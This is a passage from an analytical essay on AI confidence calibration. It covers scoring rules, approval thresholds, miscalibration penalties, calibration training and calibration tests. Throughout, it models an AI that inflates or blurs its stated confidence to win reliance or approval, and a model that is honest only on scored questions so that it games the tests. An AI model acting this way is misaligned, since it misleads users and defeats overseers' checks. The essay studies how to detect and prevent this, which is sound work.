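None of these experiments directly measures how many users are credulous. A 78% acceptance rate for wrong moves could mean that 78% of people accept everything or that everyone accepts most things. People may also accept an answer because the explanation convinces them or because they have no better idea. The estimates in the table are therefore rough, but the differences between conditions are large.

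| What users find out about errors | Evidence | Plausible credulous share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Confident advisers moved estimates 93% of the way (Sah and colleagues); people accepted 78% of wrong moves (Poelitz and colleagues) | A large majority, perhaps three quarters |
| Something, at a price | 65% never paid to check a confident adviser (Sah and colleagues) | About two thirds |
| Everything, immediately | Under 15% failed to learn an overconfident AI's habits (Li and Steyvers); models that had always been wrong still persuaded people 21% of the time (Jones and colleagues) | 10% to 20% |

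Much everyday use probably belongs in the first two rows. Jones and colleagues cite a finding that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, and people often can't check such answers quickly. A programmer who runs the AI's code immediately is closer to the third row, at least for errors that make the program fail.

The theory also leaves out a third group, people who ignore the advice, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants did about half the time. When the AI faces one user of unknown type, as in one version of the last section's model, its statement can't affect these people, so only the mix among those who listen matters. If 40% of users are credulous, 20% correct for inflation and 40% ignore the AI, two thirds of the listeners are credulous. The AI then overstates by 1.5*b*, where *b* is the extra reliance built into its objective, rather than the 2.5*b*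 implied by the 40% share among all users.

The share of credulous listeners might affect an AI's behaviour as well as its users'. By the same formula, an AI overstates its confidence by 1.3 times *b* if 75% of its listeners are credulous, and by 6.7 times *b* if 15% are, provided the confidence scale goes high enough. Users who learned the discount from the first AI would discount the second far too little. The experiments can't settle whether this would happen, because the experimenters chose the stated confidence in every experiment that varied it. Only Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted it to the audience, and they did so once, for the audience's benefit.

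## Whether penalties for miscalibration make confidence honest

If many users don't discount inflated confidence, the people who train or supervise an AI could penalize it instead. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula that grades stated probabilities against outcomes so that stating the true probability gets the best expected score.

### How a proper score rewards honesty

One such rule is the Brier score, the squared error used in the first section. If the AI states *r* and its real chance of being right is *p*, its expected loss is

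*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term depends only on the question, so the AI's stated confidence can't change it. The first is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the AI does best by being honest. On a hard question in the running example, it expects to lose 0.24 if it states 40% and 0.49 if it states 90%.

The squaring matters because if the loss were the plain difference between statement and outcome, an AI with a 90% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.18 by stating 90% and only 0.10 by stating 100%. Another proper rule is the log score, where the loss is −ln *r* after a right answer and −ln(1 − *r*) after a wrong one. Under this rule, the loss is infinite if the AI states 100% and is wrong.

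### When the AI also gains from reliance

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is the AI's best policy only if its reward doesn't otherwise depend on the confidence it states. Suppose the AI gains 1 whenever the user relies on an answer, and loses *k* times its Brier score. It can state only 90% or 40% confidence, and the user relies on the answer only if it states 90%. If the AI states 90% on a hard question, where its chance of being right is 40%, its expected penalty rises by *k* × (0.9 − 0.4)², or 0.25*k*. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to bluff only if *k* is at least 4.

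If the AI can state any number, a smaller bluff is enough. A user who takes the numbers at face value relies on answers with a stated confidence of at least 70%, so the AI need only state 70%. The penalty for this bluff is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 times *k*, so *k* must now be about 11 to keep the AI honest.

Even that weight is enough only because the running example has no questions where the AI's chance of being right is between 40% and 90%. If the chance were 69%, stating 70% would add a penalty of only 0.0001 times *k*, so *k* would have to be 10,000 to keep the AI honest. In general, the AI states 70% whenever its real chance falls short of 70% by less than 1/√*k*, so if that chance can take any value, no finite weight makes every statement honest.

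### Raising the bar

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves a general version of this result for an overseer who decides whether an AI agent may act. The agent's stated confidence is scored with a proper scoring rule, but the agent also gains from approval. Honesty remains optimal for every agent only if the approval rule ignores stated confidence, which makes the rule useless for telling good requests from bad ones. An overseer who bases approval on stated confidence therefore gives the agent a reason to distort it.

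The user can still make the right decisions by requiring a higher stated confidence than she needs. Suppose she should rely on answers with at least a 70% chance of being correct, and the penalty weight is 25, so the AI will inflate its confidence by up to 20 points to gain reliance. If she relies only on answers stated at 90% or more, the penalty for inflating an answer with a 69% chance is 25 × 0.21² = 1.10, which exceeds the AI's gain of 1. For an answer with a 71% chance the penalty is 0.90, so the AI inflates. It states 90% for every answer between 70% and 90% and tells the truth about the rest, so the user relies on exactly the answers she should.

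The table applies their formulas to the user in the running example, but with every chance of being right, from 0 to 100%, equally likely.

| Penalty weight | Furthest the AI inflates | Earned per question with the bar at 70% | Bar that sorts answers correctly | Earned with that bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 points | −0.80 | none | – |
| 11.1 | 30 points | 0.00 | 100% | 0.45 |
| 25 | 20 points | 0.25 | 90% | 0.45 |
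| 100 | 10 points | 0.40 | 80% | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.45 | 71% | 0.45 |

At a weight of 4, the bar would have to be at 120%, which no stated confidence can reach. For this case, Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving answers only some of the time. If the user relies on a random 36% of the answers stated at 100%, the AI gains from inflating its confidence to 100% only when the answer has at least a 70% chance of being correct. The user then earns 0.16 per question.

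The correct confidence bar for approval depends on the scoring rule, the chance of success at which the user breaks even, and the weight of the penalty relative to the AI's gain from approval. It doesn't depend on how many questions are easy or hard. Someone has to know the weight, which is a property of the AI's training, to set the bar correctly. Suppose the user sets it at 90%. If the weight is 11.1, the AI will claim 90% confidence in answers it is only 60% sure of. If the weight is 100, it won't inflate its confidence in answers it is less than 80% sure of, and the user will miss some good ones.

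The overseer also has to keep to her threshold. If she starts accepting "80%", the AI will state 80% for answers with as little as a 60% chance of being right. A program that decides whether an agent may act can keep to a fixed threshold more easily than a person in conversation. Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the agent knows its own chance of success, that the parties meet only once, and that the overseer can't tell an inflated 90% from an honest one.

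### What is special about the Brier score

In an earlier abstract, Lovén and Tarkoma called sharp thresholds "calibration-preserving" and said that the best achievable result was equivalent to the ideal one only under the Brier score. The revised paper drops both of these stronger claims. A sharp threshold gives the right decisions, but the AI still overstates its confidence in middling answers. A suitable threshold exists under every strictly proper score if the agent's gain from approval isn't too large.

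The Brier score gives the simplest formula for the bar, which is the break-even chance plus 1/√*k*. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a square-root rule of this kind holds only for quadratic scores. With a log score of the same weight, 25, the bar would be about 82% instead of 90%. A log score can also always keep the bar below 100%, because stating 100% risks an infinite penalty.

Approval can rise gradually instead of switching on at a single threshold. With the Brier score and a weight of 25, the probability of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at 80% confidence to 1 at 90% and still sort every answer correctly. A more gradual rise would cause some mistakes, but they would be small if the rise were nearly steep enough. The Brier score needs the least steepness among a broad class of scores. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's comparisons, the log score needed 11.6% more.

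If the user's reliance instead rises gradually, point for point with the stated confidence, an AI facing a weight of 25 adds two points to its confidence in every answer up to 98%. The user can subtract them, as she could with the AI in the first section that always added ten. Gradual reliance suits a user who can rely on an answer to any degree, but not one who must either rely on it or reject it, since she would sometimes rely on answers below 70% and sometimes reject answers above it.

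Raising the approval threshold also solves the problem only when the report is used solely to decide approval. Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish this case from those where others use the number itself, such as a clinician who reads a triage score. A commercial assistant gives the same statement to people with very different stakes. If its training fits a threshold of 90%, then a stated "90%" can mean an actual confidence anywhere from 70% to 90%, so someone who should rely on an answer only when that confidence is above 85% can't use the statement to decide.

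Making the AI's stated confidence honest would require a separate penalty on approval, equal to what the AI gains from it. In the running example, the AI would lose 1 each time the user relied on an answer. It would then gain nothing from reliance, and any proper score, however small its weight, would make honesty optimal. For a developer, this amounts to removing the reward for reliance from training, which is possible only if the developer can identify that reward.

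### Penalising averages instead of answers

A proper score grades each answer separately, but customers, journalists and regulators are more likely to notice that a company's "70%" claims come true only half the time. Guo and Shmaya model a penalty for this kind of mismatch. The sender states a probability for each case. For each stated probability, the penalty is its distance from the true frequency among all cases given that probability, multiplied by how often the sender states it and by a penalty weight. Unlike the lying costs discussed earlier, this penalty is zero for a vague claim that is accurate on average.

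In their example, a quarter of a platform's products are good and the rest are bad. A customer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so she buys only if a product is at least 50% likely to be good. The platform knows which products are good and earns 1 from each sale. Without a penalty, it could not sell anything, for the reason given in the sceptic's argument.

With a penalty, the platform can recommend all the good products and a third of the bad ones, say that each has a 50% chance of being good, and call the rest bad. The 50% figure is accurate, so the platform incurs no penalty. Each additional bad product it recommended would raise its measured miscalibration by 0.5. If the penalty weight is 1, the customer can buy only half of what the platform recommends, because if she bought more often, the platform would gain by recommending more bad products. At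 a weight of 2, she can buy everything it recommends.

The platform can also claim 100% for the same group of products. It then incurs a penalty, but each further bad product would add 1 to its miscalibration instead of 0.5. At a weight of 1, the customer can therefore buy every recommended product without giving the platform a reason to add more bad ones. The platform earns an average of 0.25 per product from either claim.

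The customer gains nothing, because half of the recommended products are bad. Guo and Shmaya prove that in the sender's best equilibrium, a customer who gets a recommendation is always indifferent between buying and not buying. A heavier penalty helps the sender by making its claims believable, and the sender uses that credibility to sell as much as possible.

The same thing can happen with the AI in the running example. It can state 70% for all the easy questions and two thirds of the hard ones, and 40% for the rest. Exactly 70% of its "70%" answers are right, so it loses nothing under even the heaviest miscalibration penalty. If the weight is at least 3.3, the user can rely on all the "70%" answers, which make up five sixths of the total, but she earns nothing from them. Honest percentages would earn her 1 point per question. A Brier score would penalise this behaviour, because each hard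 question stated at 70% adds 0.09 to the expected loss, whatever the AI states for the others.

Honest percentages are also an equilibrium if the weight is at least 2 and the user refuses to rely on anything below "90%". But Guo and Shmaya give a reason to doubt that she would keep refusing. Under a severe penalty, a sender would never risk a false claim, so a receiver who understands this should believe any claim, including "71%". The AI can then choose whichever calibrated claims make the user rely on it most.

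### Why a weak penalty leads to more extreme claims

When the penalty is weak, senders make more extreme claims and receivers act on them less often. The example with two kinds of product shows only the second effect, because the platform's calibrated claims stay at 0% and 50% whatever the penalty's weight. To show both effects, Guo and Shmaya add a third kind of product. The customer loses 2 from an eighth of the products, loses 1 from half, and gains 1 from three eighths.

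Under a severe penalty, the platform recommends all the good products and enough of the mildly bad ones so that half of its recommendations are good. Under a weak penalty, it recommends all the good products, all the very bad ones and a few of the mildly bad ones, and it truthfully claims that 60% of its recommendations are good. The table compares the two claims at a penalty weight of 1, which is too weak for the customer to buy everything the platform recommends.

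| Claimed share of good products | Share of products recommended | Miscalibration added per extra product | How often she buys a recommended product | Share of all products sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.8 | 80% | 50% |

When a platform moves a product from the rejected group to the recommended one, its miscalibration rises by the distance between its two claims. The further apart the claims are, the larger the penalty for a dishonest recommendation, and the more often customers can buy before the platform gains from dishonesty. A platform that faces a weak penalty therefore does better with claims that are far apart. Even then, customers buy only some of what it recommends, and they buy less when the penalty has a lower weight.

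In these examples the penalty is proportional to the gap between claim and truth. If the penalty for small gaps is instead close to zero, the platform exaggerates in equilibrium, but customers can infer the truth. In one case, the platform has two kinds of product and the penalty uses a distance that corresponds to the log score. When the true chance is 50%, the platform claims 82% if the penalty weight is 1 and 55% if it is 10. With either weight, the customer knows the true chance and buys every time.

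Guo and Shmaya looked for such overstatement at Redfin, a property website that labelled a house a "hot home" if it had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of being listed. They followed 2,150 houses in Cook County, Illinois, that the site identified as hot homes during two weeks of March 2018. Only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time, and the shortfall from 70% is far too large to be chance.

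They read this as the overstatement their theory predicts. The result fits that reading, but an algorithm that was simply wrong about one local market that spring would have produced it too. The test shows that the label was miscalibrated there and that whatever penalty Redfin faced didn't prevent it.

### Scoring confidence in training

An AI's words are free when a user hears them, but training can attach a score to them beforehand. The training of reasoning models commonly gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward for an answer with chance *p* of being right is

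*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

This rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true chance.

Other proper scores can reward deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that adding a reward for right answers doesn't remove this problem if the score is unbounded, like the log score. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a log score of equal weight, a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% earns 0, while an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score but avoided the problem by fixing the model's answer first and training only its stated confidence in that answer.

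The table shows how the trained models performed on the kind of question used in training and on other kinds. Damani and colleagues compared their model with one trained only on whether its answers were right, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared theirs with the original model. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Study and questions | Calibration error: without / with confidence scoring | AUROC: without / with |
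|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same kind as in training | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, same kind (trivia) | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical questions | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common-sense questions | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.64 |

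Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the score itself. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The penalties seem to have improved calibration more than they made confidence informative. Damani and colleagues' model was right 62% of the time on the questions it had trained for. Stating 62% every time would have given it a Brier score of about 0.235, and its actual score was 0.21. So most of the improvement over the ordinary model, which scored 0.37, came from no longer being overconfident on average. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, AUROC didn't rise at all. The trivia model did much better, so the result seems to depend on the questions and the method. All the models in the table had between 7 and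 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

None of these training runs also rewarded the model for being relied on. In Damani and colleagues' reward, the Brier score has a weight of 1, so stating 70% instead of 40% for an answer with a 40% chance of being right lowers the reward by only 0.09 on average, less than a tenth of the reward for a right answer. If another part of training added more than that for being relied on, the model would gain by overstating its confidence. Such rewards may already exist. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, favour answers with high stated confidence.

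### Scoring "I don't know"

Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no such credit. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their remedy is the negative mark for wrong answers from the first section. The test states a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for not answering, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). For 70% it is 7/3, so the scores are the running example's payoffs of 3, 0 and −7 divided by three. An AI would lose 1 point on average by answering a hard question and gain 0.67 by answering an easy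 one.

A reward for reliance also distorts the AI's answers less under this rule than under the Brier score, at least near the threshold. Suppose the AI gains 1 from reliance and the best and worst scores under each rule are 25 apart. Under the Brier score, it would claim 70% confidence in answers with as little as a 50% chance of being right. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, it would answer only if that chance was above 66%, because the expected penalty for a bluff grows in proportion to the shortfall below 70% instead of its square. However, the user learns only whether the answer's chance of being right is above the threshold, and someone with higher stakes would need a different threshold. A tester could vary the threshold and check whether the model withholds the answers that fall below each level, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

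They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring because they expect a few specialised tests to have little influence while many others reward guessing. If mainstream benchmarks adopted it, developers competing for high rankings would have a reason to train models to express uncertainty. The developers would get the reward, though, and users would be affected only if the models behaved in conversation as they did in the tests.

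### Whether the honesty lasts when nobody keeps score

Unlike a person who is honest only for fear of a fine, a trained model can stay calibrated after the penalties end, because its behaviour comes from rewards it received earlier and it doesn't need to work out whether a reward is still on offer. The tests in the table support this. The models received no reward for their confidence during those tests, yet most of the improvement remained when the questions resembled those in training. The improvement was smaller when the subject changed, and in one case calibration didn't improve at all.

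Developers can score confidence only on questions with known answers, such as trivia, mathematics or code that either runs or fails. Training may therefore be furthest from the subjects that matter most to users, such as career or pension advice, where there is no known answer to check against. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge answers where no simple rule can, but the trained model would then learn to predict the judge's verdict, including its mistakes. In the experiments, the model also gave its confidence as a number in a fixed format, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way would choose "I'm sure" or "I think" more carefully in ordinary conversation.

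Later training can undo the effect too. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training that scored only whether answers were right increased calibration error on other subjects from 0.40 to 0.46. A developer that trains a model on confidence scores first and human ratings second could lose some of the honesty without noticing, unless it measures calibration again before release.

A more worrying possibility is that a model can tell scored questions from unscored ones and is honest about its confidence only on the scored ones. If confidence on unscored questions doesn't affect its reward, this selective honesty earns as much as being honest everywhere. If another part of training rewards the model when people rely on its answers to unscored questions, selective honesty earns more. Tests that use questions with known answers would not reveal the difference, because the model would be honest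 on all of them.

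## What a record of good calibration shows

Users can't see which questions a developer scored in training, but they can compare an AI's past statements with how its answers turned out, or rely on an organisation that does. If answers stated at 70% have been right about 70% of the time, that seems a good reason to believe the next "70%". *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies how a self-interested forecaster would treat a listener who reasons like this.

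### The calibration test

The listener groups past forecasts by the probability stated and compares each group with what happened. For events that either happen or don't, the calibration error after *T* forecasts is, apart from a constant factor,

Σ (*N*ᶠ / *T*) × |*s*ᶠ − *f*|,

where *N*ᶠ is the number of times the forecaster stated *f*, *s*ᶠ is the share of those times that the event happened, and the sum covers every probability stated. While this error is within a set tolerance, the listener takes each new forecast at face value. If the error is too large, she stops acting on the forecasts until it falls again, and the forecaster incurs a punishment in every period it fails.

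Jain and Perchet give an example with a tolerance of 0.1 and weather that has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain? | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Blurred | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
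| Extreme | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The truthful forecaster's calibration error is zero, because it rained on four of the five "80%" days and one of the five "20%" days. The blurred forecaster's error is also zero, because it rained on three of the five "60%" days and two of the five "40%" days. The extreme forecaster is off by 20 points every time and fails.

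Yet the extreme forecasts are more useful than the blurred ones. Their Brier score over the ten days is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the blurred forecasts and 0.16 for the truthful ones. A reader who knew the extreme forecaster's habit could take "100%" to mean 80% and lose no information, but no reader could tell from a blurred "60%" whether the chance of rain that day was 80% or 20%.

The tolerance has to be generous at first, because even an honest forecaster can miss by chance. If an honest AI states 70% confidence in twenty claims, the share that turn out true will differ from 70% by more than ten points about 22% of the time. Jain and Perchet therefore let the tolerance shrink towards zero slowly enough that a truthful forecaster rarely fails.

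### How a sender can pass without being honest

Blurring, which means merging truthful forecasts, is the only distortion that can pass a calibration test in the long run. Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster who knows the true chances can merge forecasts in any way and still pass, as long as each merged forecast equals the average chance of the cases it covers. For instance, suppose the chance of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one, so that rainy and dry days are equally common in the long run. The forecaster can then state 60% after two thirds of the rainy days and a third of the dry ones, because ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%.

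Their main theorem assumes that the long-run frequencies of outcomes are stable and that the punishment for failing the calibration test is heavy. The forecaster can then do as well as if it had announced and committed to a policy for choosing its forecasts in advance. The test supplies the commitment that cheap talk lacks. Guo and Shmaya's penalty for miscalibration has a similar effect, but here the listener only has to keep a tally of forecasts and outcomes and needs no theory of what the sender wants.

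The sender decides how to use that credibility. The AI in the last section that says "70%" on all the easy questions and two thirds of the hard ones, and "40%" on the rest, has a calibration error of zero. Over 600 questions, half of them easy, the user relies on the 500 answers marked "70%", of which 350 are right, and earns

350 × 3 − 150 × 7 = 0.

Honest statements would have earned her 600 points. The AI gains from blurring because she would have relied on only 300 answers if it had been honest, and on none if she had no reason to believe what it said. If she insists on some gain before relying on an answer, the AI can say "71%" on slightly fewer hard questions, which leaves her 0.08 points per question.

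Jain and Perchet's general proof requires a punishment heavier than losing the listener's attention, because some senders could otherwise profit from failing now and then. In the running example, losing the listener's attention is enough. She listens only if about 70% or more of the answers marked "70%" or higher have been right so far, and the AI can't meet that standard in the long run if it marks more than five sixths of its answers that way.

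An AI that shares enough of the user's interests has no reason to blur. For example, the AI that gained 1 from reliance but lost 2 if the answer was wrong would lose from every hard question it labelled "70%". Other motives lead to milder blurring. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts a market whose true chance of being up is always 5% or 95%. The platform earns more when users spend longer on it, which they do when its forecasts leave them unsure, but it also gains from seeming precise. With suitable weights on these two aims, it does best by stating 15% and 85%. If it cared much more about seeming precise, it would prefer to state 0% and 100%, but those forecasts would fail the test.

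### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence of events.

The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who knows a fixed forecasting rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster picks the forecast at random and the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing how the random choice will turn out.

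Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather each day, possibly at random. It has two steps:

- Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. It could then work out each day's chance of rain and state it to the nearest 10%. On the days when it said "70%", the true chances would lie between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, chance would add an error of no more than about five points, so the total error would be at most ten.
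- The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, in a finite game where players may randomise, there must then be a single strategy that does equally well against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

The second step is surprising because the same inference usually fails outside such games. For example, every child has a mother, but no one person is the mother of every child. Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*, so the expected error is at most ten percentage points with 1,000 days and five with 8,000. The minimax proof doesn't construct the strategy, but others have found simple ones.

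A language model in ordinary use doesn't find out whether its earlier answers were correct, so it is unlikely to do this by itself. A developer who does know could add a program that replaces the model's stated confidence with a number chosen to keep the record calibrated. If the questions stay similar, the program only needs to output the model's overall accuracy so far, like the AI that always states 65%.

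An AI still does worse if it can't tell easy questions from hard ones. In the running example, such an AI could pass the test only by stating about 65% every time, and the user would never rely on it. An AI that can tell them apart gets her to rely on five answers in six. An AI can therefore be well calibrated whether it knows nothing about which questions are easy or knows a good deal and withholds it.

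### Tests that are harder to pass

Even a forecaster that cares only about its measured calibration can have a reason to lie. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one way this can happen. Suppose an AI honestly states 50% confidence on 100 answers and, by bad luck, only 45 are right. It can then say "50%" on ten later answers that it knows are right. Its "50%" answers are now right 55 times out of 110, so the ten false statements have made its measured calibration perfect.

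Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts come one after another, no measure that separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones can completely remove the temptation to misreport. But their measures shrink the possible gain from misreporting almost exponentially as the record grows, by ignoring errors small enough to be luck and adding a small amount of the Brier score. This result applies to forecasters who want a good score. An AI that gains when people rely on it would still have a reason to blur its stated confidence, because the added Brier term carries very little weight.

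Other economists have looked for tests that ignorant forecasters can't pass. The survey *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes how an agent who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass many kinds of test. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains that this is true of the tests that use only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes. The paper's test requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises, there are sequences of events on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

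That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because those sequences may be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni note that, for any finite list of processes that might generate the events, an ignorant forecaster can still choose a theory that almost certainly passes. But testing forecasts that were never needed suits AI better than people, because a tester with a frozen copy of a model can find out what confidence it would have stated in thousands of other cases.

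Comparing two forecasters is more practical. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's accuracy separately for every combination of forecasts. Suppose an honest AI rates the same 600 answers as the AI that blurs. On 200 of them, the honest AI says "40%" and the other says "70%", and only 80 turn out to be right. Comparing their forecasts reveals the blurring, which neither record would show alone. An informed forecaster always passes this test in the long run, and an ignorant one rarely does when tested alongside an informed one. But if both AIs had blurred the same answers, perhaps because their developers rewarded the same things, their forecasts would not disagree and the test would miss the blurring.

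A tester could also offer a contract that only a real expert would accept. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that such a contract can exist if experts are able to find things out, but not if their only advantage is what they already believe, since an ignorant forecaster could hold the same beliefs. In the paper's example, either of two outcomes may occur, and a pilot study reduces the chance of wrongly ruling one out from 50% to 37.5%. Suppose the contract pays 7 and charges 16 if the forecaster rules out the outcome that occurs. A forecaster who has to guess between two equally likely outcomes loses 1 on average, while one who can run the study gains 1 on average, minus the study's cost.

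The distinction resembles the one between an AI that guesses and one that can search for evidence or run code. However, even this contract deters only those ignorant forecasters who know they are unsure. Commercial assistants also have no contract to refuse, so the contract is more useful as a guide to what can reveal expertise than as a test of current products.

### What a calibrated record guarantees

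Jain and Perchet prove that a user who follows calibrated statements has no regret, meaning that for each statement, taken separately, no single fixed response would have earned her more in the long run. In the running example, she earns nothing by relying on every "70%" answer, but she would have earned nothing by ignoring them all, too. Relying on the "40%" answers would have lost her 3 points each.

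A calibration test makes credulous users better off. They lose half a point per question to an AI that says "90%" every time, and that AI would fail the test with an error of 25 points. Users of an AI that passes don't need to work out its motives or learn how much to discount its numbers, because each number, taken literally, is correct on average. An AI under the test can't keep inflating its confidence, in the sense of stating more than the outcomes justify.

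The blurred statements are also worthless only to the user whose threshold the AI targeted. The table shows how users with other stakes would do, in points per question. The first user gains 4 from relying on a right answer and loses 6 from relying on a wrong one, so she needs a 60% chance that an answer is right before relying on it. The third gains 2 and loses 8, so she needs an 80% chance.

| Chance she needs before relying | No statements | Blurred statements | Honest statements |
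|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

No user who acts on well-calibrated confidence statements does worse than she would without them. But absence of regret is a modest standard, because it compares what the user earned only with what she could have earned from the same statements. It doesn't account for what better statements would have told her.

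A receiver who learns from experience instead of testing the sender's calibration can end up worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a receiver who responds to each message with whatever action has worked best after that message in the past, as many standard learning algorithms do. In their example, an event has either a 20% or an 80% chance of happening. For the first half of the time, the sender says "low" when the chance is 20% and "high" when it is 80%, and then it swaps the two messages. The receiver's averages adjust slowly, so the receiver keeps acting on what the messages used to mean. The sender earns 28/11, or about 2.5, per period, compared with the 2 it could get under a calibration test. In the second half, the receiver's average earnings fall from 6.4 to 3.6.

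### What a record should report

A calibration figure needs at least two others beside it, a measure of discrimination such as AUROC and the Brier score compared with a baseline. The 2025 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* defines this comparison as the improvement over always stating the average. In the running example, always stating 65% scores 0.2275, and an honest AI scores 0.165, which is 27% better.

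| Habit | Calibration error | AUROC | Improvement on baseline | Worth to a user who knows the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 points | 0.77 | 27% | 1 |
| Adds ten points | 10 points | 0.77 | 23% | 1 |
| Blurs to "70%" and "40%" | 0 points | 0.59 | 5% | 0 |
| Always states 65% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

Someone who chose an AI by calibration alone would rank the second row last, below two that are useless. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of expertise. They also show that someone else can repair a forecaster's calibration. A program can replace each forecast with how often the event happened in earlier cases that received the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least its calibration part, but it can't recover distinctions that the forecaster never made.

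A Brier score means little without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, all since superseded, on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, without letting them look anything up. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always stating the average frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. The models were therefore only 11% to 15% better than a forecaster who knew that frequency but never read the questions. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse than that forecaster.

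A user with particular stakes would learn most from the raw counts of how often the AI made each statement and how often it was right when it did. From these she can calculate her own expected earnings and every figure in the table except those in the last column. But the counts can't distinguish the AI that blurs from an honest but less able AI whose answers really do have either a 70% or a 40% chance of being right, because the two have exactly the same record. To tell them apart, a tester needs evidence from outside the record, such as the model's internal probabilities or a second AI's assessment of the same answers.

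Most users have no calibration record to consult. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports gave results for dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included it, but later releases did not. Most of the tests already record whether each answer is right, so to measure calibration, developers would only need to collect a confidence statement with each answer.

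### When the questions or the model change

A calibration record describes an AI's performance only on the questions it came from. Suppose the honest AI and the AI that blurs have equally good records, and then users start asking harder questions, so that only 20% are easy instead of half. The honest AI's "90%" answers are still right 90% of the time, because it bases each statement only on the question it is answering. If the AI that blurs keeps saying "70%" as before, those answers are now right only 54% of the time, and a user who trusts them loses 1.2 points per question.

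Separate records for each subject would make blurring harder. Suppose half the questions are about programming, where 80% are easy, and half are about law, where 20% are easy. The AI's "70%" answers are right 83% of the time in programming and 54% of the time in law, which average out to 70% in a combined record. If the AI had to be calibrated in each subject, its best option would be to say "80%" on every programming question and "70%" on a third of the legal ones. The user would then earn half a point per question instead of nothing. Narrower subjects would leave less room to blur, but each would need enough answers to rule out luck.

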